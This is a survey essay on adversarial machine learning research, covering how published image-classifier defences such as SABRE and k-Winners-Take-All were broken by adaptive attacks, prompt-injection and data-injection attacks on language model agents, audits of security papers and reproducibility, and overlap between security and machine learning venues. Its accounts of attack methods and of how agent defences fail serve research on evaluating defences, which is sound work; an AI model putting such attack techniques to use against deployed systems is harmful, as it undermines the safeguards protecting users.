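In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose 13 defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences and broke all of them. The designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

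One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is useless a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these changes by averaging gradients from 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture. The accuracy of the strongest version fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

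Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to a picture and checking how much the network's scores changed. The designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered the picture under attack until the network gave it the same scores as a natural picture of a different kind of object, even with noise added. The detector then caught none of the altered pictures, though it flagged some natural ones by mistake.

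A third defence appeared strong by accident. Its last step took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm, which gives back the original score. Rounding errors in this step made the gradient unreliable, and removing the step broke the defence.

Most of these designers had tried to follow Carlini and Wagner's 2017 advice, but many had reused an "adaptive" attack built by someone else for a different defence. A reviewer who checked only whether the paper contained an adaptive attack would have been satisfied. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame earlier papers on broken defences, which presented the attack that worked without explaining how it was found. Their own paper therefore also describes their failed attempts.

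Some of the 13 papers contained warning signs. In one, changes of up to half the brightness range did not reduce accuracy on MNIST to zero. But Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the paper on detection by noise, partly because it reported so few results. A reviewer would have had to ask for more results or attack the defence themselves.

### SABRE, broken four times

SABRE (Diallo and Patras, IEEE S&P 2024) filters noise out of a picture before a network classifies it. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced this result to one line of the code used to test SABRE.

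The line applied BPDA, the method Athalye and colleagues had invented for defences without a usable gradient. It made the attack proceed as if SABRE's filter left pictures unchanged. But the filter did have a usable gradient, so the line replaced good information with a poor guess. When Carlini removed it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The designers then released three more versions of the code, and he broke each of them:

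| Version | What the designers changed | How Carlini changed the attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| Second | Rounded every pixel to one decimal place | Put BPDA back, around the rounding | 0% |
| Third | Rounded to eight levels inside the filter | Skipped the rounding while searching | 0% |
| Fourth | Removed all the rounding | Reversed the attack's direction | 4% |

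In the second version, the designers used a rounding function whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, so an attacker who followed it moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini had to train that version's CIFAR-10 network himself. The designers conceded the first break, but when he wrote about the fourth break, they had not agreed to check his examples.

The published paper also contained results that no correct test could produce. SABRE reportedly kept 92.66% accuracy when every pixel could change by half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture plain gray. On recordings of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under one. Both results fail checks in the 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. To show how easy they were to catch, Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the checklist and a picture of the paper, and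 it identified both. However, he had told it which paragraph or figure to look at, while a reviewer would have to search all 13 pages.

The designers replied that ordinary recordings contain noise too, so a filter that removes more noise from attacked recordings could leave them cleaner than the originals. They also argued that an attack might not find the gray picture even though it exists. That is true, but it means the attack was too weak to show how robust SABRE was.

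SABRE's designers had written that it was almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. When asked, they explained that by "adaptive" they meant running several existing attacks and counting the most successful. They considered an attack designed specifically for SABRE to be outside the paper's scope. Reviewers who knew the usual meaning of "adaptive" may well have assumed that the designers had tested SABRE against such an attack.

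Carlini noted that IEEE S&P had also accepted AI-Guardian, a defence with a flawed evaluation, the year before. He argued that near-perfect robustness tempts reviewers because it looks more exciting than a small improvement.

### Defences for language models

Weak testing was also the problem with most of the language model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025. The 2025 survey *Agentic AI Security* finds that most research on protecting AI agents still uses only fixed attacks.

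A defence that stops known attacks can still fail against a new kind. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports tests on agents built on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had trained to resist prompt injection. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, with or without extra defences. Attacks that inject misleading data instead of instructions succeeded 22% to 50% of the time against every defence but the strictest version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from and what it has influenced, even indirectly. Some of the other designers had only promised to stop injected instructions, so these results don't prove that they tested badly.

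It is also getting harder to show that a defence has failed. Javier Rando and three colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argued this at DLSP in 2025 and, under a blunter title, at ICML in 2026. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with image classifiers. Researchers testing a classifier can agree to change each pixel by at most 8 intensity levels and count the wrong labels, but an attacker can write anything to a language model, and someone has to decide whether the reply was harmful.

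Researchers often use another language model to classify replies as harmful or safe. But if a filter blocks every reply that one model classifies as harmful, and a similar model scores the defence, the score will be nearly perfect even if both models miss the same dangerous replies. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a reviewer who tries to repeat an attack may be testing a different system.

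Rando, Zhang and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the field has stopped studying toy problems and started on real ones, which were always this hard. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the most determined attacker. They want researchers to declare whether a paper is meant to expose a real danger or advance scientific understanding, and they recommend small, precisely defined problems for the second purpose.

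The image defences that survived are a poor template for defending language models. Adversarial training has the drawbacks Goodfellow described at DLS and, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), works less well as models grow. The guarantees from adding random noise take a lot of computing and usually cover only changes too small for a person to notice.

### Whether one community reviews better

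The main studies of broken defences from named conferences are:

| Study | Where the defences appeared | How the attackers chose them | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | IEEE S&P | One prominent defence | 1 of 1 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | ICLR | Every eligible paper from one year | 7 of 9, one of them partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | One for each idea | 13 of 13 |
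| Carlini, 2024 | IEEE S&P | One defence | 1 of 1 |

The machine learning conferences had 20 broken defences and the security conferences had two, or three with AI-Guardian, but these counts aren't enough to compare their records. The machine learning conferences publish far more papers, and nobody seems to have counted how many defences either group accepted. Three broken defences would be a terrible record for S&P if it accepted four of this kind in those years, but a good one if it accepted 30 and someone had seriously tried to break the rest.

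The attackers also chose which defences to test. Tramèr and colleagues didn't drop any defence that proved hard to break, but they had picked their 13 to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all 13 doesn't show what share of defences fail. The ICLR study comes closest to a fair sample because it covered every eligible paper, but it covers only one year, before the 2019 guide existed, and no similar study exists for a security conference. SABRE's reviewers had five more years of advice to draw on.

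The reviewers at security and machine learning conferences also overlap. Papernot helped run the reviewing at both S&P and NeurIPS in 2023, and a paper rejected by one conference can be submitted to the other. A fair comparison would have one team attack every defence that either kind of conference accepted in the same year, spending the same time on each.

The warning signs in the accepted papers are more informative than the totals. ICLR's reviewers accepted a defence that did better against a stronger attacker than a weaker one, and S&P's accepted SABRE, which did better under attack than without it. S&P also accepted it without a test against an attack designed for it, although security researchers are used to assuming that the attacker knows the system.

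### A track for refutations

Conferences could make such mistakes easier to correct after publication if reviewers in both fields miss them. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate track for papers that challenge published work. NeurIPS published the proposal in its position paper track.

Journals can retract a paper or print a correction, but the large machine learning conferences mostly leave this to the authors. ICLR allows public comments, though few people read them. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that better reviewing would solve the problem, because reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, and finding and proving a deep flaw often takes longer. One of their examples is a privacy paper that won an award at ICML in 2022. Carlini and two colleagues responded that its method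 protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, and that one of its proofs assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove.

Under the proposal, reviewers would judge whether a critique was correct, dealt with something important and helped later research. The criticized authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Reviewing might not be anonymous, because the evidence could include public exchanges between the two sides.

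The objection that main conferences already publish good refutations is largely true for attacks on defences, since ICML published the study of ICLR's defences and NeurIPS published the one on the 13 defences. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that such papers have a harder time in review, because many reviewers don't care about the criticised work and a few may have helped write it. A short paper about one defence, like Carlini's on SABRE, would probably benefit most from a separate track for refutations.

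Refutations can also be wrong. One team reported that a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this case and suggest several rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers. That would help, but would require more work from people who are already short of time.

The proposal soon found support in statistics, where *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals* (Li, 2025) called for a similar platform after describing serious errors in the proofs of two published papers. In one proof, the authors assumed that two very large vectors must have a large product, but the product of two perpendicular vectors is zero whatever their size. Both papers had appeared in journals, which have slower reviewing and formal corrections that conferences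 lack, but these had not prevented the errors.

NeurIPS put the proposal on the agenda of a 2025 panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, and has since adopted a narrower measure. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invites researchers to repeat published experiments, is an official NeurIPS track for the first time in 2026, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment, with presentations only in Sydney, where the conference opens on December 6.

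Repeating SABRE's experiments with the original code would probably have given the same high accuracy, because the faulty attack was part of that code.

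## Audits of machine learning papers published at security conferences

An auditor checks a set of accepted papers, including ones nobody has reason to doubt, against the same list of possible mistakes. The researchers who broke published defences, by contrast, mostly chose their own targets. An audit seldom proves a result wrong, but it can show how common a mistake is.

### Ten pitfalls in thirty papers

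Arp, Quiring and colleagues listed ten mistakes that researchers make when they apply machine learning to security in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020). They looked for these mistakes in 30 papers published over about ten years at the four main security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper, discussed it with a third present, and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. The study appeared at USENIX Security in 2022.

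Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a shorter version, give the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data doesn't represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time | 10% |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information it wouldn't have in practice, such as later samples | 57% |
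| Spurious correlations | The model relies on an accident of the data | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | They don't compare the system with enough other methods, including simple ones | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | They report figures that hide the errors that matter | 33% |
| Base rate fallacy | They forget how rare attacks are when interpreting the results | 10% |
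| Lab-only evaluation | They don't test under realistic conditions or discuss the practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | They ignore attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |

The base rate fallacy is easy to commit because a detector's detection and false alarm rates can sound excellent even when about half its alarms are false. For example, given 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless events, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events raises 99 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

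The shares rise to 90% for sampling bias and 73% for data snooping when they include papers that partly dealt with the problem. Inappropriate threat models affect more than half of the papers, a poor result for conferences whose reviewers are used to thinking about attackers. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls.

Arp and colleagues also tested how much the pitfalls can matter, in one case using AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who samples without checking the source may therefore get harmless apps from one place and malware from another.

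To measure the effect, they built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to the first and 1,000 from Google Play to the second. For a classifier using the features of DREBIN, a well-known malware detector, the results were:

| | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
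| Share of malware caught | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| Missed per 1,000 malicious apps | 36 | 154 |

The classifier missed four times as much malware in the second dataset, but its accuracy hardly changed because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. A program that labeled every app harmless would have been 91% accurate. In the first dataset, the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned to tell which store an app came from.

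In another test, a simple rule that only counted network packets beat a detector built from neural networks. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of malicious packets and the detector caught 88.2%. The recorded attack was so conspicuous that almost any method would have detected it.

Arp and colleagues also asked 135 authors of the 30 papers for their views. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the papers, and all accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls. On average they counted 2.77 pitfalls. Authors who felt badly treated may have been less likely to answer.

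Arp and colleagues picked the 30 papers as representative of work that uses machine learning prominently. The sample wasn't random, and each 10% in the table is only three papers. The percentages are good evidence that these mistakes get past reviewers at the main security conferences, but poor estimates of how often they do. The experiments show how large the effect of a pitfall can be, but they don't measure how far results in the 30 papers were exaggerated. All 30 used learning as a tool, for instance to find malware, so the audit provides little evidence about research on attacks against learning systems.

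### What 88 papers assumed about attackers

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues went through all 1,549 papers that the same four conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. They included every paper that met their definition, so their counts for those years don't depend on sampling. They also published a list of the papers they excluded, so readers can check those decisions.

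Of the 88 papers, 78 considered only deep learning. Only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in money, and they counted expenses but not people's time. Papers on attacks usually measured the attacker's effort by the number of queries.

The papers also used the same terms for different attackers, as examples on Apruzzese and colleagues' poster show. In one paper, a "white-box" attacker knows the training data. In another, a "white-box" attacker knows the model but not the training data, and a third paper calls this kind of attacker "gray-box". One "black-box" attacker has no data for building a substitute model, while another already has models trained for the same task. A defence that stops the first black-box attacker might fail against the second, so readers can't tell from the label alone which of these attackers a defence stops.

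Three case studies compare these assumptions with practice. In the first, a security company supplied about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues closely examined a small number of the others and found simple tricks that had been known for decades, with no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

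But this sample was unlikely to contain the most successful attacks. A carefully optimized page could make the detector confident that the page was harmless, which would exclude it from the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove the claim in their title and call for forensic methods that could detect such attacks.

The second case study describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers block attacks on a large scale, including those that need many queries, and don't always use machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so spammers may not learn what gave them away. A researcher who attacks only a deep learning model skips most of the defenses a real spammer would have to get past.

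The third is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution. The third-place team needed 608 but submitted first, so an attacker with little time might reasonably prefer its method. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no adversarial machine learning.

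Apruzzese and colleagues ask researchers to define the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities in relation to the whole system, and to count human effort among the resources required. They ask companies to make collaboration easier, for instance by paying for reported flaws and publishing outlines of their systems. They also want researchers to release their code, which only half of the papers had done, and to learn from mistakes rather than assign blame.

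Their most debatable request is that researchers value defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against an attacker who knows the system wherever possible. Fabio Pierazzi co-wrote both papers, and the two positions are compatible if designers report both tests and say which attacker the defence is meant to stop. Many broken defences were a problem because their designers had claimed they could withstand the stronger attacker.

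Three case studies are a small sample, and companies willing to share data may be unusual. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) provides broader evidence. It compares the threat models of the six most studied attacks with 271 practitioners' answers about how they use AI, and finds that researchers often assume the attacker has more access than is common in practice.

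### Trying to run the code

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried to find every paper published at the four main security conferences between 2013 and 2022 that trained a machine learning model and reported its results. They found 744. The study took an estimated eight person-years.

The auditors searched for each paper's code and followed its instructions. If the code didn't run, they spent up to an hour trying to fix it. They trained models for at most ten hours and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

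| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with code | 40% of 744 |
| Code that didn't run | 56% of 298 |
| Code that ran but lacked files, settings or useful output | 18% of 298 |
| Code that gave different results | 4% of 298 |
| Code that gave the published results | 20% of 298 |

Olszewski and colleagues could therefore reproduce the results of about 60 papers, 8% of the total. The results of the other 92% could be correct. Much of the code failed because it depended on software that had since changed, which is more likely for a paper from 2013 than for one from 2022. One program ran but printed only "DONE!", and another needed data from a $1,000 oscilloscope. The one-hour limit must also have excluded some programs that researchers could have repaired with more time. Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge that a reproduced result may still be wrong, as SABRE's would have been.

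They also compared the years before and after 2020, when USENIX Security introduced a committee to check code. They found no statistically significant rise in the share of papers with code (p = 0.068) and concluded that such committees had not yet achieved their goals. That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison covered all four conferences and only USENIX had a committee during those years. At USENIX, code that had gone through the committee worked more often than code that hadn't. However, authors volunteered for the check, and those with working code had more reason to do so.

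Two years later, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues examined four other security conferences in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025) and reported that 40% of artifacts ran. Their institute, FICS at the University of Florida, puts the sample at over 2,000 papers in *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025). The papers cover security research in general, so the 40% figure isn't specific to machine learning.

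*Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, presented in July 2026, covers 97 artifacts from two security and privacy conferences. All had earned a badge for reproduced results, but ISI's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (2026) reports significant room for improvement in how easy they are to reuse.

### The same kind of audit for language models

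*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), written with three members of Arp's team, repeated the exercise for newer research on language models and security. It reviewed all 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that met its criteria, from the four main security conferences and four software engineering conferences. Over half were about the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding software flaws.

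Each paper had at least one of nine pitfalls. The five most common were:

| Pitfall | Papers affected, of 72 | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper doesn't identify the exact model version | 62 | 0 |
| The model may have seen the test material in training | 47 | 10 |
| Authors apply findings from one model to others without testing them | 34 | 5 |
| The input is too long, so the model receives only part of it | 24 | 10 |
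| Authors use one fixed or inadequate prompt | 23 | 5 |

The second row includes 27 papers in which the problem was likely but unproven. Companies rarely disclose what data they trained a model on, so even careful authors often can't rule out the problem.

The problem in the first row is easier to fix and can matter a great deal. Evertz and colleagues tried 1,000 attacks on each of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 4.6% succeeded against the earlier version and 16.1% against the later one. If researchers measured attacks on the earlier version, then added a defence and tested it after OpenAI had switched to the later one, a defence that halved the success rate would appear to have raised it from 4.6% to about 8%.

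This audit covers every paper that met its criteria, so it avoids the earlier study's sampling problem. But it stops at 2024, and the reviewers judged some pitfalls by plausibility rather than proof. Its totals also combine security and software engineering papers, and none of the eight conferences is a machine learning conference.

### Nothing comparable across the two fields

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to implement 255 machine learning papers from 1984 to 2017 without using their authors' code. According to Olszewski and colleagues, 62% of these attempts succeeded.

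This 62% and the 20% for security papers come from different tests, so they don't show that machine learning research is three times as reliable. Raff tested whether a paper described its method well enough for someone else to rebuild it. Olszewski and colleagues tested whether old code still worked after an hour's effort. A clearly written paper with broken code could pass the first test and fail the second. Raff's sample also consisted of papers that someone had chosen to implement, and few of them can have been about attacks.

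None of these studies applied one standard to both communities, so they can't show which community's reviewers let more mistakes through. Such a comparison is feasible, though. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) compared more than 300 papers from four areas, including computer vision and language processing but not security, on the same measures. Health research did worse than the other areas on every measure but one.

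Software may make a larger comparison practical. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes language model tools for checking papers and their code, tested against the judgements of Arp's and Olszewski's teams. If the tools prove reliable, researchers could use them to compare papers about attacks published at NeurIPS and CCS in the same year.

The choice of standard would still affect an audit's result. USENIX would exclude a paper that only measures how fragile a classifier is, and such a paper would also do poorly on Apruzzese and colleagues' questions about money and real systems. A fairer checklist would start from each paper's claims and could borrow from the 2019 guide to testing defences.

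## Who published and served where, and how the venues differ

The organizers of several venues said they wanted to bring the two fields together. Those of ICML's 2019 workshop aimed to gather experts from machine learning, security and privacy, and Papernot wanted SaTML to help develop a unified community. But the same few people may have gone to all the meetings while everyone else stayed in their own field. Programmes and committee lists can't settle this, but they show who took part in the other field's venues and how often.

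### Sixteen papers and where they appeared

The table below lists mostly well-known papers on attacks, defences or both. It favours papers connected with the joint venues, so it illustrates the routes papers took but can't show how common each route was. According to DBLP, Pin-Yu Chen and four colleagues presented ZOO, a black-box attack, at AISec in 2017.

Preprints don't count as presentations. The home field is a judgement about where the authors mostly published at the time. "Both" covers mixed teams and people who already worked in both fields.

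| Paper | First presentation | Final publication | Authors' home field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of attacks (Huang and colleagues) | AISec 2010, invited talk | AISec 2011 | Both |
| Poisoning support vector machines (Biggio and others) | ICML 2012 | ICML 2012 | Both |
| Evasion attacks at test time (Biggio and others) | ECML PKDD 2013, a European machine learning conference | ECML PKDD 2013 | Both |
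| Adversarial examples for deep networks (Szegedy and others) | ICLR 2014 | ICLR 2014 | Machine learning |
| Defensive distillation (Papernot and others) | IEEE S&P 2016 | IEEE S&P 2016 | Security |
| Three attacks that broke distillation (Carlini and Wagner) | IEEE S&P 2017 | IEEE S&P 2017 | Security |
| Ten broken detectors (Carlini and Wagner) | AISec 2017 | AISec 2017 | Security |
| ZOO (Chen and others) | AISec 2017 | AISec 2017 | Machine learning |
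| BadNets (Gu and colleagues) | NIPS 2017 workshop | *IEEE Access*, 2019 | Security |
| Provable defence (Wong and Kolter) | NIPS 2017 workshop | ICML 2018 | Machine learning |
| Audio adversarial examples (Carlini and Wagner) | DLS 2018 | DLS 2018 | Security |
| Obfuscated gradients (Athalye and colleagues) | ICML 2018 | ICML 2018 | Security |
| Thirteen broken defences (Tramèr and colleagues) | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2020 | Both |
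| Indirect prompt injection (Greshake and colleagues) | ICML 2023 workshop | AISec 2023 | Security |
| Capture-the-flag contest (Debenedetti and colleagues) | SaTML 2024, as a contest | NeurIPS 2024 | Both |
| Why attacks on language models are hard to study (Rando and colleagues) | DLSP 2025 | ICML 2026 | Both |

Ten of the papers came from teams that worked in a single field, and seven of those appeared at a venue in that field. Only two were clearly published in the other field. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published their study of broken ICLR defences at ICML, where the designers of such defences were likely to see it, and Chen's team published ZOO at a security workshop. The tenth paper, BadNets, appeared in a general engineering journal.

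Teams that belonged to both fields published five of their six papers at machine learning venues. They may have wanted the larger audience, though six papers are too few to be sure.

Five papers moved from one venue to another. As the archival rules would suggest, all five started at venues that didn't formally publish them, either a workshop at a machine learning conference, the extended-abstract track at DLSP or a SaTML contest. Greshake's team took its paper from a machine learning audience to a security one, and Rando's team did the reverse.

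Carlini co-wrote six of the 16 papers, and nine have at least one of Biggio, Carlini and Tramèr as a co-author. A different selection would give different numbers, but almost any list of well-known papers in this field would include several by Carlini.

### People with roles at several venues

The next table lists who organized, reviewed or spoke at the venues. Writing a paper doesn't count as a role, and a dash means only that no role was found. "Editor" means that dblp lists the person as an editor of the AISec proceedings.

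| Person | AISec | DLS or DLSP | Workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | SaTML | Invited meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Papernot | Keynote 2018 | Reviewer 2018 | Organizer 2017, 2018, 2019 | Program chair 2023, co-chair 2024 | Speaker, Palo Alto 2017 |
| Nicholas Carlini | Editor 2019, 2021 | Keynotes 2019, 2022, 2024; program co-chair 2020 | Reviewer 2017, speaker 2021 | – | Organizer, Dagstuhl 2022; speaker, Stanford 2026 |
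| Battista Biggio | Editor 2017–2019 | Reviewer 2018, program chair 2020 | Speaker 2022 | – | Organizer, Dagstuhl 2022 |
| Florian Tramèr | Editor 2022, 2023 | Session chair 2020, panellist 2022 | Reviewer 2017; organizer 2018, 2019; speaker 2021 | – | Speaker and session chair, Stanford 2026 |
| Bo Li | – | Reviewer and session chair 2018 | Organizer 2017, 2019, 2021; speaker 2023 | Steering committee 2026 | – |
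| Dawn Song | – | Steering committee and keynote 2018 | Organizer 2017, 2019, 2021, 2026 | – | Organizer and speaker, Palo Alto 2017 |
| David Evans | – | Keynote 2018, steering committee 2020 | Organizer 2019 | Reviewer 2026 | Organizer and speaker, Palo Alto 2017 |
| Alina Oprea | Keynote 2024 | Reviewer 2018, keynote 2022 | – | Reviewer 2026 | – |
| Konrad Rieck | Reviewer 2024–2026 | Reviewer 2018, steering committee 2020 | – | Program chair 2026 | Organizer, Dagstuhl 2022 |
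| Lorenzo Cavallaro | Editor 2019; reviewer 2025, 2026 | Reviewer 2018; session chair 2020, 2022 | – | Reviewer 2026 | – |

All ten had a role at DLS or DLSP, so this IEEE S&P workshop may have been the best place for them to meet one another. Eight served on its committees or gave keynotes in 2018, its first year (IEEE lists Papernot, Biggio, Li, Oprea, Rieck and Cavallaro as reviewers). Only Papernot had a role in every column. For the 2026 IEEE S&P itself, Papernot was a program chair and Oprea was the general chair, according to the symposium's *Organizing Committee* page.

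Papernot helped organize a workshop at NeurIPS in 2018, between the better-known meetings of 2017 and 2019. In *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning*, Papernot, Steinhardt and colleagues argued that researchers had designed learning algorithms for harmless environments. For example, the algorithms typically assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, which an attacker has every reason to violate. Tramèr and Kamalika Chaudhuri also helped organize the workshop, and Chaudhuri had helped organize the Palo Alto meeting the year before.

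Nearly everyone in the table is best known as a security researcher or became known for work on attacks. This is partly because the table lists people who served at several venues, and security researchers started three of those venues. But Song, Evans, Papernot and Tramèr also organized workshops at machine learning conferences, while few people from machine learning have helped run AISec. Security researchers who went to machine learning venues seem to have done most of the organizing.

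### How much the committees overlap

The venues' program committees overlap less than their organizers do. Of the 125 people on SaTML's 2026 program committee, ten also reviewed for AISec that year, and at least 28, a little over a fifth, reviewed for AISec at least once from 2024 to 2026. IEEE lists 27 reviewers for DLSP in 2025, six of whom had reviewed for AISec the year before.

The chairs are more closely connected. Rieck and Lea Schönherr, two of SaTML's four general and program chairs in 2026, reviewed for AISec that year. Six of the 23 reviewers for the first DLS workshop edited an AISec volume before or after it.

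AISec's editors have changed often, though. Thirty-seven people edited its first 17 volumes. Six of them, including Biggio and Xinyun Chen, edited three each, and nobody edited more. Some of the 37 may have been officers of CCS who had little to do with the workshop, but even without them the turnover would be high.

These figures count names, so they can't show what field a reviewer came from. A committee could replace all its members every year and still consist entirely of security researchers.

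### What the venues offer

| Venue | Host community | Archival? | What authors can submit | Subject balance | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISec | Security | Yes | Research, position, SoK and, since 2026, benchmark papers | 24 of 39 papers on learning systems in 2026 | Every year since 2008 |
| DLS, later DLSP | Security | Full papers only | Papers of up to six pages, extended abstracts of up to three | 12 of 16 on learning systems in 2025 | Eight editions from 2018 to 2025 |
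| Workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Machine learning | No | Mostly short papers, sometimes published work, ideas or demonstrations | Almost entirely learning systems since 2019 | A 2007 workshop, then a changing series from 2017 |
| Dagstuhl, Palo Alto and Stanford | Mixed, with security researchers prominent | No | Talks and discussions | Mostly learning systems, with some security applications | Occasional |
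| SaTML | Its own community, under IEEE | Yes | Research, position and SoK papers | Mostly learning systems, including privacy and fairness | Every year since 2023 |

A workshop's host conference affects who comes across its papers by chance. A malware researcher attending CCS can drop in on AISec on the last day, and someone studying optimization can drop in on a security workshop at ICML. SaTML has no host conference, so it doesn't get visitors this way.

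The security workshops have remained the main place for work that uses learning as a security tool. Even there, the balance shifted early, though unevenly, towards papers on attacking or protecting learning systems. At AISec, these made up six of the 11 full papers in 2017 and three of nine in 2018. At DLS, their share rose from 10 of 21 in 2018 to eight of 11 in 2020, when IEEE's programme put only three papers in the session on deep learning for security.

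AISec, unlike the machine learning workshops, has run long enough for people to return after many years. Benjamin Rubinstein, one of its early editors, co-wrote a paper there in 2024 on using rounding errors to defeat certified defences. Such returns are less likely at NeurIPS because of the yearly competition for places. Security conferences also start workshops on new subjects. IEEE lists one on secure agents, SAGAI, for the 2027 symposium.

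### What nobody has counted

There seems to be no published count of attack papers by type of venue, and no study of citations between the two fields. The closest available figure comes from a survey by Apruzzese and colleagues, which covered 88 papers from the four main security conferences. These were 5.7% of the papers the conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, or about 29 a year. If 1% of NeurIPS's main-track papers in 2025 were on the subject, NeurIPS alone would have published 53. The years differ and the 1% is invented, but the example shows how a subject can be prominent in security while most of its papers appear at machine learning venues.

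The difference in size would also complicate a citation study. Suppose machine learning venues have published 900 papers on attacks and security venues have published 100. A security researcher who cited 40 of these papers without regard to field would, on average, cite 36 from machine learning and four from security. If the researcher instead cites 30 and ten, they are citing security papers two and a half times as often as expected, even though three quarters of the citations still go to machine learning, a share that could be mistaken for close attention to that field.

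Self-citations can also inflate counts of citations between security and machine learning venues. When Carlini cites one of his IEEE S&P papers in an ICML paper, the citation counts as a link between the fields, even though he already knew the work. A useful study would exclude self-citations and check whether any citations between the fields remain.

### A joined field or a few travellers

Most of the frequent organizers came from security, but some people from machine learning have also become regulars. Pin-Yu Chen and Sijia Liu, who organized the AdvML Frontiers workshop at ICML in 2022, co-wrote a paper at AISec in 2025 on making language models forget selected data, and Liu reviewed for SaTML in 2026. Wieland Brendel, who studies machine vision at Tübingen, gave a DLS keynote in 2020, the year that he, Tramèr, Carlini and Aleksander Madry broke 13 defences. Zico Kolter, Been Kim and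 Timnit Gebru, all from machine learning, are on SaTML's steering committee.

A change in what people outside these circles do would be better evidence. The best example is adaptive attacks, which became standard in defence papers within three years of Carlini and Wagner's advice at AISec, so the advice must have reached hundreds of researchers who had never attended a security workshop.

But they could easily have heard it at ICML in 2018, where the study of obfuscated gradients reached a much larger audience. Carlini and Wagner co-wrote that paper too, and might have written it even if AISec had never existed. The custom was also fragile, since many designers of language model defences dropped it. If the two communities had really merged, newcomers would probably have learned the custom from colleagues, or reviewers would have stopped them.

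ICLR's rules point the same way, since a paper at CCS or SaTML still doesn't count towards qualifying as one of its reviewers.

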